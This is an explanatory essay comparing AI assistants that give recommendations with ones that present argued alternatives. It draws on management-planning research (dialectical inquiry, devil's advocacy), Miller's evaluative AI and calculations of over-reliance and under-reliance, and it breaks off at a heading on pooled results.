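# AI Assistants That Present Argued Alternatives Instead of Recommendations

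## What an assistant can offer: a verdict, a critique or argued alternatives

A person who asks an AI assistant for help with a choice can get a recommendation, or verdict, which names one option as the one to choose, with or without reasons. The assistant can instead present argued alternatives, meaning two or more options with reasons for and against each, without recommending one. Which format leads people to better decisions, and which leaves more of their own judgment intact, is an empirical question older than AI assistants. Management researchers began studying a version of it in 1969, and psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have since studied it in other ways.

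Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, point out that research on decision-making typically treats advice as a verdict, a recommendation about which alternative to choose. They added three types: a recommendation about which alternative not to choose, information about the alternatives, and a recommendation about how to make the decision. According to a summary in The Psychologist, people mostly wanted information about the alternatives, and welcomed a plain "go for option X" only in particular circumstances, such as when they had explicitly asked an expert for it. What people prefer may differ from what helps them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes recent generative-AI tools that help users evaluate alternatives instead of recommending one, but finds no existing model of how such tools influence their users.

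### One decision, five answers

Suppose a firm of twelve people makes cargo bicycles and must sign a one-year contract for 2,000 wheels. Aldine charges £41 a wheel, delivers in six weeks and has a single factory. Brook charges £46 and delivers in ten days. The difference in price comes to £10,000 over the year. The owner gives an assistant these facts, together with the firm's order book, and asks which supplier to sign with. Any of these could come back:

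1. Sign with Aldine.
2. Sign with Aldine. It saves £10,000 a year, and your orders have been steady enough for you to plan six weeks ahead.
3. Sign with Aldine, for the saving and because your orders are steady. Against this plan: it assumes that orders stay steady. One very good month would empty your shelves for six weeks, and a fire at Aldine's factory would stop you altogether.
4. Plan one assumes that demand stays steady and that customers buy on price: sign with Aldine and spend the £10,000 on lower prices. Plan two assumes that demand will jump about and that customers leave when a bicycle is late: sign with Brook and treat the £10,000 as the cost of never running out.
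5. Aldine. For: £10,000 saved. Against: a six-week wait and a single factory. Brook. For: ten-day delivery, so less stock to hold. Against: a higher price, which you pay even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

A bare recommendation (answer 1) only names an option. A recommendation with explanation (answer 2) adds reasons that all support that option, including any reasons for rejecting its rival. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this kind of explanation persuasive and proposes an "evaluative AI" that would give evidence for and against whatever options a person is considering. Management researchers would class both answers as the expert approach, in which a single report recommends one plan and doesn't criticize it. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a 1984 experiment, Charles Schwenk treats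 this as the traditional arrangement in companies, where staff experts do the analysis and propose the strategy.

Answer 3, a recommendation with critique, corresponds to devil's advocacy, in which a recommended plan is followed by a critique that offers no rival plan. In *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, Chanin and Shapiro (1982) had teams of business students use the method in a management game. They break it into four steps: someone develops a plan, that person presents it at a briefing, management criticises it, and the team writes a final plan.

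A plan with counterplan (answer 4) corresponds to dialectical inquiry, in which two plans are argued from the same data but opposed assumptions. Chanin and Shapiro also tested a related method, in which three "vice presidents" of a simulated firm each drew up a conflicting plan from the same computer printouts. The team debated the pros and cons of all three, then agreed on one set of assumptions and one decision. *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, the 1969 paper in which Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry, gives two tests for a planning method: it should expose the assumptions under a plan, and it should suggest new and more relevant ones. The critique in answer 3 exposes the assumption of steady orders, but only the counterplan replaces it with another assumption and sets out what the firm would do if that one held.

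In its purest form, "argued alternatives" means options with pros and cons but no verdict (answer 5) and no advocate for any plan. The planning experiments have no standard name for this, and the nearest equivalents are conditions in recent AI experiments. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), participants in the "hypothesis-driven" condition explored evidence and uncertainty without seeing a recommendation. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used the same label for a display that gave the evidence for and against every possible answer and hid the AI's own answer.

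The old names therefore fit the new question imperfectly, mainly because devil's advocacy still contains a recommendation. The owner who reads answer 3 is deciding whether to accept Aldine despite the doubts raised, and nobody has made a case for Brook. An experiment in which devil's advocacy beats the expert approach shows that criticism improves a verdict, or what people do with one, but not what happens when the adviser gives no verdict. Schwenk's participants, for example, were influenced by an "expert report" when they made their final recommendations. The devil's advocate treatment reduced that influence, but dialectical inquiry did not, even though it supplied a rival plan. The planning experiments therefore only partly test an assistant that withholds its verdict.

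An assistant that withholds its verdict can still lead the user to one, because it selects the pros and cons, and their number and strength can favour one answer. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, participants judged whether a house would sell at a low, medium or high price. For one house, the evidence shown was all favourable to "medium" and strongly against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

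### Four meanings of preserved judgment

People who worry that AI advice erodes judgment may have any of four things in mind, and a format can protect one while damaging another.

The easiest outcome to measure is whether the user is right when the AI is wrong. Two rates describe it. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user's answers match, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the user's answers differ from. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants in each AI-supported condition six correct and four incorrect AI predictions, and looked separately at how they responded to each kind. If a participant went along with three of the four incorrect predictions and departed from one of the six correct ones, over-reliance would be 3/4, or 75%, and under-reliance would be 1/6, or about 17%.

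Neither rate means much alone, since a person can bring over-reliance down to zero by contradicting the AI every time. For a choice between two options, the user's accuracy follows from both rates and from the AI's own accuracy *p*:

accuracy = *p* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − over-reliance)

In a hypothetical example, users who get a recommendation follow the AI in 75% of the cases where it is wrong (over-reliance) and reject it in 15% of the cases where it is right (under-reliance). For users who get argued alternatives, the figures are 50% and 25%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, users with argued alternatives are more accurate, at 65% compared with 61%. If it is right 90% of the time, they are less accurate, at 72.5% compared with 79%. The two formats give equal accuracy when the AI is right about 71% of the time. Researchers need AI errors to study, so they choose questions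 that the AI often gets wrong. Le and colleagues used twelve questions, and the AI was wrong on six. A format that does better in such a test could still make people less accurate when they use a better assistant, at least if their habits stay the same as the assistant improves, which they may not.

When the AI's answer stayed hidden, Le and colleagues computed both rates from whether participants' answers matched it, which doesn't quite measure reliance. Someone who guesses at random among three price bands will match a wrong hidden answer a third of the time without relying on the AI.

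Both rates also count every answer as either right or wrong. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. Suppose the bicycle maker gives each of two shipments an 80% chance of arriving on time. One arrives on time, which gives (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the other is late, which gives (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.34. An owner who had said 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so misplaced confidence scores worse here than admitting ignorance.

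Preserved judgment can also mean keeping one's own standard of evidence. The tools for this come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions in which a person must say yes or no on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check the outputs of AI systems. It separates sensitivity, how well a person tells true cases from false ones, from the criterion, how much evidence the person demands before saying yes. Both come from the hit rate *H* (the share of true cases that get a yes) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of false cases that get a yes):

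sensitivity *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Here Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive criterion is strict, and a negative one is lenient.

Suppose two buyers vet 200 suppliers, of which 100 are reliable. The strict buyer approves 69 of the reliable suppliers and 7 of the others. Those rates give Z-values of about 0.50 and −1.48, so the buyer's sensitivity is 1.97 and the criterion is +0.49. The lenient buyer approves 93 of the reliable suppliers and 31 of the others, which gives the same sensitivity and a criterion of −0.49. Each buyer judges 162 of the 200 suppliers correctly. They would therefore get the same accuracy score, although the strict buyer's mistakes are mostly good suppliers turned away and the lenient buyer's are mostly bad suppliers approved.

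Benk and Miller found a difference of this kind when 290 people judged whether sets of sixteen words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. But in all three conditions that included an AI recommendation, people demanded less evidence than the group with no AI, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from that group. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it was not necessarily a change for the worse. The group with no AI was very strict, with a criterion of about 1.16, and recommendations lowered it by only 0.19 to 0.34, towards the neutral point. Whether a stricter standard is better depends on which errors are worse for the decision being made. An investigator naming suspects has more reason to be strict than a nurse deciding whom to send for a second look.

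Another outcome to measure is the skill people keep once the assistant is gone. An owner who follows an excellent assistant on every contract will make excellent choices, but may be no better at choosing suppliers a year later. Measuring this skill requires taking the assistant away, giving people new cases, ideally after some time, and comparing their results with those of people who practised without it. Le and colleagues mention interfaces that withhold the AI's answer and show only an explanation, on the theory that people who must work through it will learn more.

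Last, preserved judgment can mean feeling in charge of the choice. Miller emphasizes this feeling, which he calls internal locus of control, and ties it to who decides which options get examined and when. Researchers usually ask people about it in questionnaires. Schwenk's participants reported greater satisfaction with the process after devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than after the expert approach, though satisfaction is only a rough proxy for control. The feeling can also be mistaken. The people who all chose "medium" for the same house had no recommendation to follow, and each could truthfully say that the decision was their own. An owner who asks for a verdict, reads it and then signs with the supplier it didn't recommend has kept full control of the choice.

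### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No single type of study covers all five formats and all four meanings, and the type of study can affect the result. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies of the planning methods since Mason's. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, 1983) had earlier given a reason for such a split. The field researchers worked with real groups on ill-defined problems but had no comparison group. The experimenters had comparison groups, but they tested individuals on well-defined financial predictions and left out the debate, which Chanin considers a major part of the method. Experiments with groups that argue before deciding fill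 some of that gap, but they mix the effect of the format with the effect of working in a group.

Theory can explain why a verdict might crowd out a person's own thinking and when it should not, but it can't show how large the effect is. In debiasing experiments, people think of reasons why their first judgment may be wrong, with no adviser involved, which isolates the mental step that a list of cons is supposed to prompt. Medical trials of decision aids come closest to answer 5 in decisions that matter to the people making them. Many of those decisions have no answer that is correct for every patient, which makes accuracy hard to score.

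Experiments with AI systems can compare the formats directly on questions with known answers. So far they have mostly used short tasks and lay participants. Benk and Miller recruited theirs through Prolific, an online panel, as did Le and colleagues. Studies of professionals and of everyday use provide the expertise and time span that these experiments lack, so they are better suited to detecting loss of skill. But when people in such studies choose how much to rely on an assistant, those who rely on it most may have differed from the rest before they started.

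## The theoretical case for and against withholding a recommendation

The case for argued alternatives began with C. West Churchman's claim that a decision maker can learn nothing from a figure until somebody has assumed something about the world it came from. Churchman made this argument in *Hegelian Inquiring System* (1966), a Berkeley working paper, three years before Mason published his planning method. *Assumptional Analysis*, a later paper on the method, credits both men with the approach. Miller reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from the psychology of decision making. Neither argument establishes whether people who get good arguments but no recommendation will weigh them well.

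### Two stories from the same data

Churchman wanted to know how to design an "inquiring system", where inquiry is any activity that produces knowledge (Linden, Kuhn and colleagues, 2007, *Churchman's Inquiring Systems*). In one of his examples, a firm deciding how much stock to hold looks up what it has paid in the past to place an order and finds a figure of *k* dollars. Churchman denies that this figure is information yet. Part of it may be penalties that the present supplier charges for emergency orders, and the firm might never pay them if it controlled its own source of supply. "An order costs *k* dollars" is therefore short for a much longer statement about how the whole system works. Churchman calls such a picture of the whole a *Weltanschauung*, or world view, and holds that a datum counts for or against a policy only in combination with one.

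This makes fairly precise the complaint that a single expert plan hides its assumptions. The reader sees the data and the conclusion, but not the world view that connects them, and could check every figure without finding anything wrong. Mason thought the planning techniques of his day often failed in this way. A critique can expose the plan's world view, but only a counterplan gives the manager another way to interpret the same figures. *Dialectic Decision Support Systems* (Jarupathirun and Zahedi, 2004) describes Mason's method as one in which the plan is the thesis, the counterplan is the antithesis, and managers form a new and broader plan, the synthesis, out of the conflict.

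Churchman sketched in symbols how to build the two sides. His method starts with a set of data, a set of world views and a set of proposals. Combining the data with a world view *W* yields information, *I*(*W*). The credence, or degree of support, that this information gives a proposal *T* is C[*T*, *I*(*W*)]. To argue for plan A, the designer picks the world view that makes C[A, *I*(*W*)] as large as possible. The counterplan B is whichever other proposal can reach the highest credence under a world view of its own. The designer therefore works from the policy to the model to the data, whereas analysts usually start with data and use a model to find the best policy.

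Churchman calls B the plan's "deadliest enemy", so the rival to "sign with Aldine" is a worked-out case for Brook, not simply "don't sign with Aldine". The synthesis removes the conflict instead of finding a compromise. In his example, a mother whose two sons are fighting over a toy takes them to the playground, where the quarrel stops mattering. The bicycle maker might similarly redesign the bicycle around a standard wheel that any wholesaler stocks.

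Later papers gave further justifications for the method. *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* expressed mathematically the principle that people can understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate on it. *Dialectical Decision Theory* recommends the method as a guard against solving the wrong problem. Churchman imagines a traveller comparing the cost and time of four ways to make a trip, when the real aim is to communicate with a distant colleague. A recommendation to take the train would answer the traveller's question without showing that the trip may be unnecessary.

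Some researchers question whether the counterplan is necessary. Cosier suggests that a devil's advocate may deliver the benefits of examining assumptions without specifying another course of action. Jarupathirun and Zahedi would have software ask the user questions, such as how much damage would follow if the opposite assumption were true. Whether a critique or a question is enough depends on whether people can find a replacement assumption themselves, which can't be determined from theory. Churchman also questioned stopping at two plans, because there could be three or more serious proposals and setting two against each other does not rule out a bias they share. Both plans for the bicycle maker, for instance, assume that the firm needs a single supplier.

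### Miller's premises and the replies to them

Miller introduces his argument with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what it thinks is the right decision, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, does the same for any other option you raise, and never tells you which to choose. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Prudence sounded more appealing to them, but Miller expects that in practice people will often opt for less work and get worse results.

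The argument itself runs roughly as follows:

1. People handle recommendations badly. They ignore good ones and follow bad ones, and explanations have not cured this.
2. One cause is that a recommendation takes control from the decision maker.
3. Another is that people decide by forming hypotheses and testing them, while a justified recommendation supplies support for one hypothesis only.
4. A support tool should therefore supply evidence for and against the hypotheses that the person wants to examine, and need not recommend any of them.

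On control, Miller argues that a user who finds Bluster's reasons unconvincing gets no further help, because the system can explain why Brook is worse than Aldine but can't make the case for Brook. This is a fair complaint about a system that only argues for its own recommendation, but a weaker one about a system that gives the arguments for each option along with a verdict, since adding the verdict doesn't remove any of the arguments.

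Delegating can also be a way of exercising control. Churchman compares the person who trusts experts to a manager, who hands over authority whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including the experts' occasional mistakes. Checking an expert's advice properly would take years of training, so trusting the expert may well be the better choice. But Churchman adds that a person needs evidence to judge whether an expert deserves trust, and somebody has to supply that evidence too. He also argues that this reasoning fails on questions of ultimate value, because the experts disagree or nobody can say who they are. How much the bicycle maker should care about keeping its delivery promises is such a question, which gives an assistant some reason to withhold a recommendation however accurate its forecasts are.

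An accurate adviser's verdict on a question of fact is itself evidence. Suppose an AI has been right on 90% of similar yes/no questions, whichever answer was correct. The user's own evidence makes "no" 70% likely, but the AI says "yes". If the AI's errors are independent of the user's evidence, the user should multiply their 3-to-7 odds for "yes" by 9 to 1, which gives 27 to 7, or about 79% for "yes". Without the verdict, the user stays at 70% for "no" unless the arguments persuade them otherwise.

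A perfect reasoner with enough time would never expect to do worse for hearing the recommendation as well as the arguments, because they would give it exactly the weight the assistant's track record deserved. The accuracy case for withholding therefore has to rest on the claim that real people give recommendations the wrong weight, even with the opposing arguments in front of them. Miller's support for that claim is mixed. He cites experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, or even increased it, but also lists some in which explanations helped. He concedes that the studies showing a lack of engagement used general participants with little at stake. He also asks why people would pay attention to evidence if they ignore recommendations and explanations. He answers that evaluative AI gives them more control and follows a process they would naturally follow anyway.

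Miller draws on two accounts of reasoning for that process. The philosopher Charles Peirce described abduction, in which a person notices something surprising, generates possible explanations, judges how plausible each one is, settles on one, and reconsiders if new evidence arrives. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues built their data/frame theory from studies of expert decision makers. Experts adjust their frame, or working model of the situation, to fit the data, and use it to guide their search for more. They first use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones, then consider these one at a time, and good experts look for evidence for and against each one. Miller does not want to suppress the intuitive step, and cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did significantly better than deliberate hypothesis testing.

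One of Miller's examples complicates the conclusion. In J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of anaesthesiology residents, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from residents who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports Miller's proposal for a tool that responds to the user's hypothesis with contrary evidence. It gives less support to an even-handed list of pros and cons, which may encourage the undirected open-mindedness that helped the residents so little. It may also support giving a recommendation, if the assistant offers it as a first conclusion and then presents evidence against it. However, the residents were testing their own conclusions, and people may be less critical of one that a machine gives them.

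Miller also proposes six criteria for good decision support, five of them based on a list of "cardinal decision issues" by Frank Yates and Georges Potworowski. A good tool helps people to

- identify options and narrow them down;
- see the possible outcomes of each;
- judge which outcomes are likely;
- see how each option would affect the people with a stake in it;
- make trade-offs between options;
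- understand how the tool works and when it fails.

By his scoring, a bare recommendation helps partly with outcomes and their likelihood, but only for the recommended option, and doesn't help with the other criteria. Adding an explanation makes the tool understandable and helps somewhat with trade-offs. Evaluative AI meets every criterion except the one about stakeholders, which no format he compares meets. The criteria cover the kinds of help a tool offers, but not the accuracy of its advice or the user's time, and a comparison that included both could come out differently.

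Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI takes time, and doubts that it will reduce the mental effort of deciding. He reserves it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Recommendations may be better when stakes are low, time is short or an organisation must make decisions at scale. Churchman thought his own design belonged to a "leisure class" with no need to count hours. He imagines a citizen who must vote on world poverty, the national economy and city traffic, any one of which would take a lifetime to understand. This citizen needs issues presented in whichever way informs people best in a fixed amount of time. It would be fair to test AI assistants the same way, because the format that works best when readers have forty minutes may not work best when they have four.

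### How a weak option can get a strong case

A balanced presentation of alternatives can mislead. In Churchman's notation, C[B, *I*(*W*)] is the credence that plan B would deserve *if* the world were as *W* describes it. The designer chose *W* to make that credence high, so a strong case for B is little evidence that *W* is true.

Say the assistant argues for one supplier, Aldine, assuming steady demand, and for another, Brook, assuming erratic demand. Each supplier has a 90% chance of being the better choice if its own assumption holds, and a 10% chance if the other one does. The owner reads two equally strong cases. But if the order book makes steady demand 95% likely, the chance that Aldine is the better choice is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. Both cases are accurate, but the owner hasn't learned from them how likely each assumption is.

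Printing that likelihood beside each case would address this, but it would also bring the display closer to a recommendation. The more faithfully a display conveys the strength of each side, the more easily an owner can infer the verdict, as with "steady demand: 95%". Miller warns that showing a probability for every option may fix people's attention on the top one. He suggests that a system could highlight every option whose probability is close enough to the highest, perhaps without giving the numbers. His prototype for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and prints them in bold. With a loose cut-off, a doctor would see the same three names in bold whether the system rated them at 34%, 32% and 30% or at 55%, 25% and 16%.

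A bare verdict also leaves out how confident the assistant is, since "sign with Aldine" reads the same at 51% as at 99%. This makes close calls look settled, which is the opposite of the error a balanced display produces. Which error does more harm depends partly on how often the options are close, and a general-purpose assistant will get many questions where they are not.

### The break-even condition

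For yes/no questions that have a right answer, the trade-off between the two formats follows from the accuracy formula. With *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance, its first term covers the AI's right answers, where the user is right by agreeing, and its second covers the wrong ones, where the user is right by disagreeing:

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

The formula gives only an upper limit when there are three or more options, because a user can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

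Now suppose that withholding the verdict lowers over-reliance by an amount *D* and raises under-reliance by an amount *R*. Subtracting the accuracy with a verdict from the accuracy without one leaves

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*D* − *pR*

Withholding therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)*D* is greater than *pR*. If *D* and *R* are both positive, then *D*/*R* must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*), and the formats tie when *p* = *D*/(*D* + *R*). If the AI is right half the time, the fall in over-reliance only has to be larger than the rise in under-reliance. At 80% accuracy the fall must be more than four times the rise, and at 95% more than nineteen times.

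Suppose surveyors inspect 200 roofs and must say whether each one needs replacing, with help from an AI that is right about 160 roofs and wrong about 40. When they see the AI's verdict, the surveyors follow 28 of the 40 wrong answers (over-reliance of 70%) and reject 16 of the 160 right ones (under-reliance of 10%). They judge 12 + 144 = 156 roofs correctly, or 78%. When they see only the arguments, their answers match 16 of the wrong answers (40%) and differ from 32 of the right ones (20%), so they judge 24 + 128 = 152 roofs correctly, or 76%. Over-reliance falls by 30 points and under-reliance rises by only 10, but the surveyors are less accurate because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. The two approaches would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, of roofs. If it were right about only 70% and the surveyors' rates of over-reliance and under-reliance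 stayed the same, they would judge 74% of roofs correctly without the verdict and 72% with it.

Surveyors who copied the 80% accurate AI would have judged 160 roofs correctly and beaten both groups. Users do better than the AI alone only if they catch more of its mistakes than they add of their own, which means (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) must exceed *pu*. Even if withholding the recommendation eliminated over-reliance, it could raise accuracy by no more than (1 − *p*) times the original over-reliance rate. For an AI that is right 95% of the time and an over-reliance rate of 70%, that is 3.5 percentage points.

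*D* may not be large either. An AI that has misjudged a roof may well produce misleading arguments about it, and withholding the recommendation does not correct those arguments. Experiments are needed to measure how large *D* and *R* are in practice.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If they aren't, each side of the inequality should be multiplied by the average harm of the mistakes it counts. In the roof example, (1 − *p*)*D* is 0.06 and *pR* is 0.08, so withholding would be better if matching a wrong answer were, on average, more than a third more harmful than departing from a right one. The calculation should also include the extra time spent reading arguments.

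Since *p* differs between kinds of question, an assistant need not use the same format for all of them. If its confidence were well calibrated, and *D* and *R* were the same for easy and hard roofs, it could give the surveyors a verdict when it was more than 75% sure and only the arguments otherwise. They would presumably soon learn that a missing verdict meant doubt. Alternatively, Miller suggests letting the user explore the options and choose, then having the tool intervene if it disagrees strongly enough. That might keep most of the fall in over-reliance while limiting the rise in under-reliance, although people may be harder to persuade once they have committed to an answer.

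## Business-planning studies with field cases and single decision makers

Mason first tried dialectical inquiry on a real planning problem at RMK Abrasives, and reported the results in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. According to Simko (1992, *An empirical investigation of dialectical inquiry in group problem-solving technologies*), the top executives had split into two camps that disagreed about almost everything basic to running the firm. Each camp's view depended on assumptions that nobody had time to test before the decision was due.

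Mason got permission to stage a debate, in which he presented both sides himself and allowed no new evidence. He took ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that each could support either plan. The executives were arguing about the assumptions each camp used to interpret the figures, though they had thought they were arguing about the figures themselves. After they had watched the debate, Mason asked them to write a new plan in light of the contradictions he had exposed.

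### Later field cases and what counted as success

In later versions the managers did the arguing themselves. James Emshoff and Ian Mitroff published a four-step procedure in 1978, which Simko describes. Applied to the bicycle maker from earlier, it would go roughly like this:

1. The managers start from the existing strategy and work back to what must be true for it to make sense. "Sign with Aldine" needs steady orders and customers who care mainly about price.
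2. They reverse each assumption and return to the data to see whether a rival strategy now looks reasonable. If orders are erratic, the same order book may support signing with Brook.
3. They pool all the strategies and assumptions, and draw up a list of assumptions that everyone can accept.
4. They derive the best strategy from that list.

The managers also rated each assumption for importance and certainty, which helped focus the debate. An important but doubtful assumption, such as steady orders, deserves more argument than one that is trivial or undisputed.

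In a case that Mason and Mitroff published in 1979 under the disguised name "Majestic Metals", managers debated first within their groups and then between them before agreeing on a decision. According to *Dialectical Approach*, a summary of the method as Mason and Mitroff described it in 1981, managers finish by discarding the unacceptable assumptions. Where two assumptions compete, they either rework them until both sides can accept them or devise a simple test to decide between them. For example, the bicycle maker could count how often in the past three years a month's orders would have used up its stock.

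Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, present the method as a way to handle ill-structured problems, where people disagree even about what the problem is. They wanted each group to use the debate to learn why the other saw the situation differently, rather than to win, and to notice that its own assumptions were choices.

The researchers judged success mainly by what the method revealed and how managers reacted. Mason cited RMK as evidence that the method reveals assumptions. He and Mitroff concluded that it had helped the managers at Majestic Metals base their decision on the broadest possible knowledge. But Cosier, Ruble and Aplin pointed out in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978) that the field studies had found generally positive reactions but had not shown that performance or plans improved.

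None of this work had a control group, because the field researchers were not trying to compare dialectical inquiry with anything else. Mitroff regarded it as a way for people to learn and invent new options, not to pick the best option from a fixed list, so a score for choosing correctly would not have measured what he valued in it. A control group would also have been hard to arrange, because a company makes a given strategic decision only once. Researchers could not also observe RMK making the same decision from an ordinary expert report.

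That leaves many other possible explanations. Mason and Mitroff wrote that their studies often began when a company had become disillusioned with its usual planning methods. Such a company was almost certain to welcome something new, and a skilled outsider with several days of senior managers' attention might have helped it with almost any procedure. Mason had also invented the method he was assessing. Even without a control group, the RMK case does support the narrower claim that intelligent people can misidentify what they disagree about, and that arguing two plans from the same figures can reveal the mistake.

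### Predicting numbers from conflicting advice

Cosier, Schwenk and their colleagues wanted controlled comparisons, so they ran laboratory experiments in which students, rather than executives, read reports alone and then made predictions or decisions. This removed the debate, but it let the researchers vary only the format of the advice.

Many of these experiments used a cue-prediction task, in which the participant sees a few numbers, called cues, and forecasts another number that depends on them. The experimenter sets the relationship in advance, including how much of the outcome is unpredictable, and can therefore measure exactly how far each forecast is from the truth. Researchers call this multiple-cue probability learning because people can gradually learn how much each cue matters.

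In one such study by Cosier and colleagues, 84 MBA students made three sets of predictions with advice from others. Some students got advice that the researchers had programmed to conflict, and others got advice that more or less agreed. Simko reports that students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This is an early reason not to judge an advice format by how useful people say it is.

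Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, compared three planning formats. They asked 96 business undergraduates to predict companies' price/earnings ratios (share price divided by earnings per share). The students based their predictions on how easily each company could pay its short-term bills, how fast it sold its inventory, and how much debt it had relative to equity. One group read an expert's plan for making the predictions, another read the plan with a critique, and a third read the plan with a counterplan. Schwenk and Cosier interpreted their results as favouring the critique. They argued that a critique encourages readers to question the expert's assumptions and form new ones from the data, whereas a counterplan pushes them to choose between two contradictory plans, and they may simply adopt the assumptions of one.

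An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a price/earnings ratio starts at 10. The expert's plan adds 8 if a company can easily pay its bills and 2 if it has little debt, while the counterplan adds 2 for the first and 8 for the second. The true rule adds 5 for each. For a company that pays its bills easily but has heavy debt, the plan predicts 18 and the counterplan predicts 12, but the true ratio is 15. A student who picks either the plan or the counterplan is off by 3, while one who averages them is right. If the counterplan's rule were the true one, the true ratio would be 12. A student who picked the counterplan would be right, one who averaged would be off by 3, and one who stuck with the plan would be off by 6.

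The measured value of a counterplan therefore depends on where the experimenter has placed the correct answer. Cosier's *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980) is consistent with this. It compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in three decision-making contexts and found no significant difference between them when averaged over the contexts. But the context seemed to matter a good deal for people who used dialectical inquiry, and the order in which people met the contexts also mattered.

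This is another form of the break-even problem. A counterplan helps when the expert is wrong in the direction the counterplan happens to correct, but it can do harm when the expert is right.

Schwenk ran a further version in 1982 that comes closer to isolating what makes conflict useful. As well as the three usual formats, it had one with both a critique and a counterplan. This gives all four combinations:

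| | No counterplan | Counterplan |
|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | Expert approach | Dialectical inquiry |
| **Critique** | Devil's advocacy | Combined method |

According to Simko, the two formats with a critique did better than the two without one. If that holds up, a rival plan adds little unless someone also criticizes the original. A list of options with points for and against each (answer 5 in the supplier example) contains criticism, so in this respect it is closer to the combined method than to a bare plan and counterplan. Unlike the combined method, it doesn't start with an expert's plan for the reader to accept or reject.

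### Running a shop and planning for a charity

In other experiments, people made decisions instead of forecasts. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin reported one in 1978 in which 108 business undergraduates each managed a small simulated shop that sold two products. Over eight rounds, they decided on price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion. The students were not told that the researchers had set up three markets that worked in different ways. After the second round, students received an expert's plan, a plan with a critique, a plan with a counterplan, or no planning information.

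The outcome was profit in dollars. Students with the critique earned more than those with the counterplan or the expert's plan in all three markets, but more than those with no planning information in only two. Advice of any kind can do harm if it is wrong for the market, and a comparison between formats can reveal this only if some people get no advice. Cosier and colleagues concluded that the conflict in dialectical inquiry seemed valuable, but that another method might present it better.

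Because students running an imaginary shop may not behave like professional planners, Cosier and Aplin (1980) recruited 32 planners from the United Way of America, a charity, and randomly assigned them to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. Each planner received a case and a committee report by post, worked alone, and sent back a plan for judges to rate. The dialectical inquiry plans were generally worse. Judges thought they took too little risk, and rated the degree of risk in the devil's advocacy plans as significantly more appropriate.

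One possible reason for the caution is that people who read two strong, opposed plans look for a way to avoid choosing. The bicycle maker, for example, might split its order between Aldine and Brook, even if that meant losing a volume discount and managing two contracts. But the study was very small. If the conditions were equal in size, each had eight planners, and a comparison between two groups of eight has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.5 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average planner in the better group ahead of about 93% of the other group. The study would usually have missed smaller differences, which are more plausible, and it probably overestimated any that reached significance.

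Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, also used an open-ended business case. Participants suggested alternative strategies for a company and then made recommendations. Six groups received the expert approach, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on videotape, and a seventh, the control group, received no help.

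People who read the written critique came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read either the expert's report or the plan and counterplan. They also came up with fewer "functional area" alternatives (changes within a single part of the business, such as marketing) than the control group. The critique seems to have shifted their attention from individual departments to the direction of the whole company. But the videotaped versions of the expert approach and dialectical inquiry also reduced the number of functional alternatives, and there is no obvious explanation for why their written versions did not. With seven groups and several outcomes, some of these differences may be due to chance.

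Schwenk's measures also don't show whether the decisions improved. The number of strategies a person lists doesn't measure their quality, and the written critique's advantage in strategic alternatives was only over the other written reports, not over having no help. The critique also reduced the expert report's influence on the final recommendations, but that is a benefit only if the report deserved less influence than it got. For an AI assistant, the same result could mean less over-reliance or more under-reliance.

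### What the pooled results say

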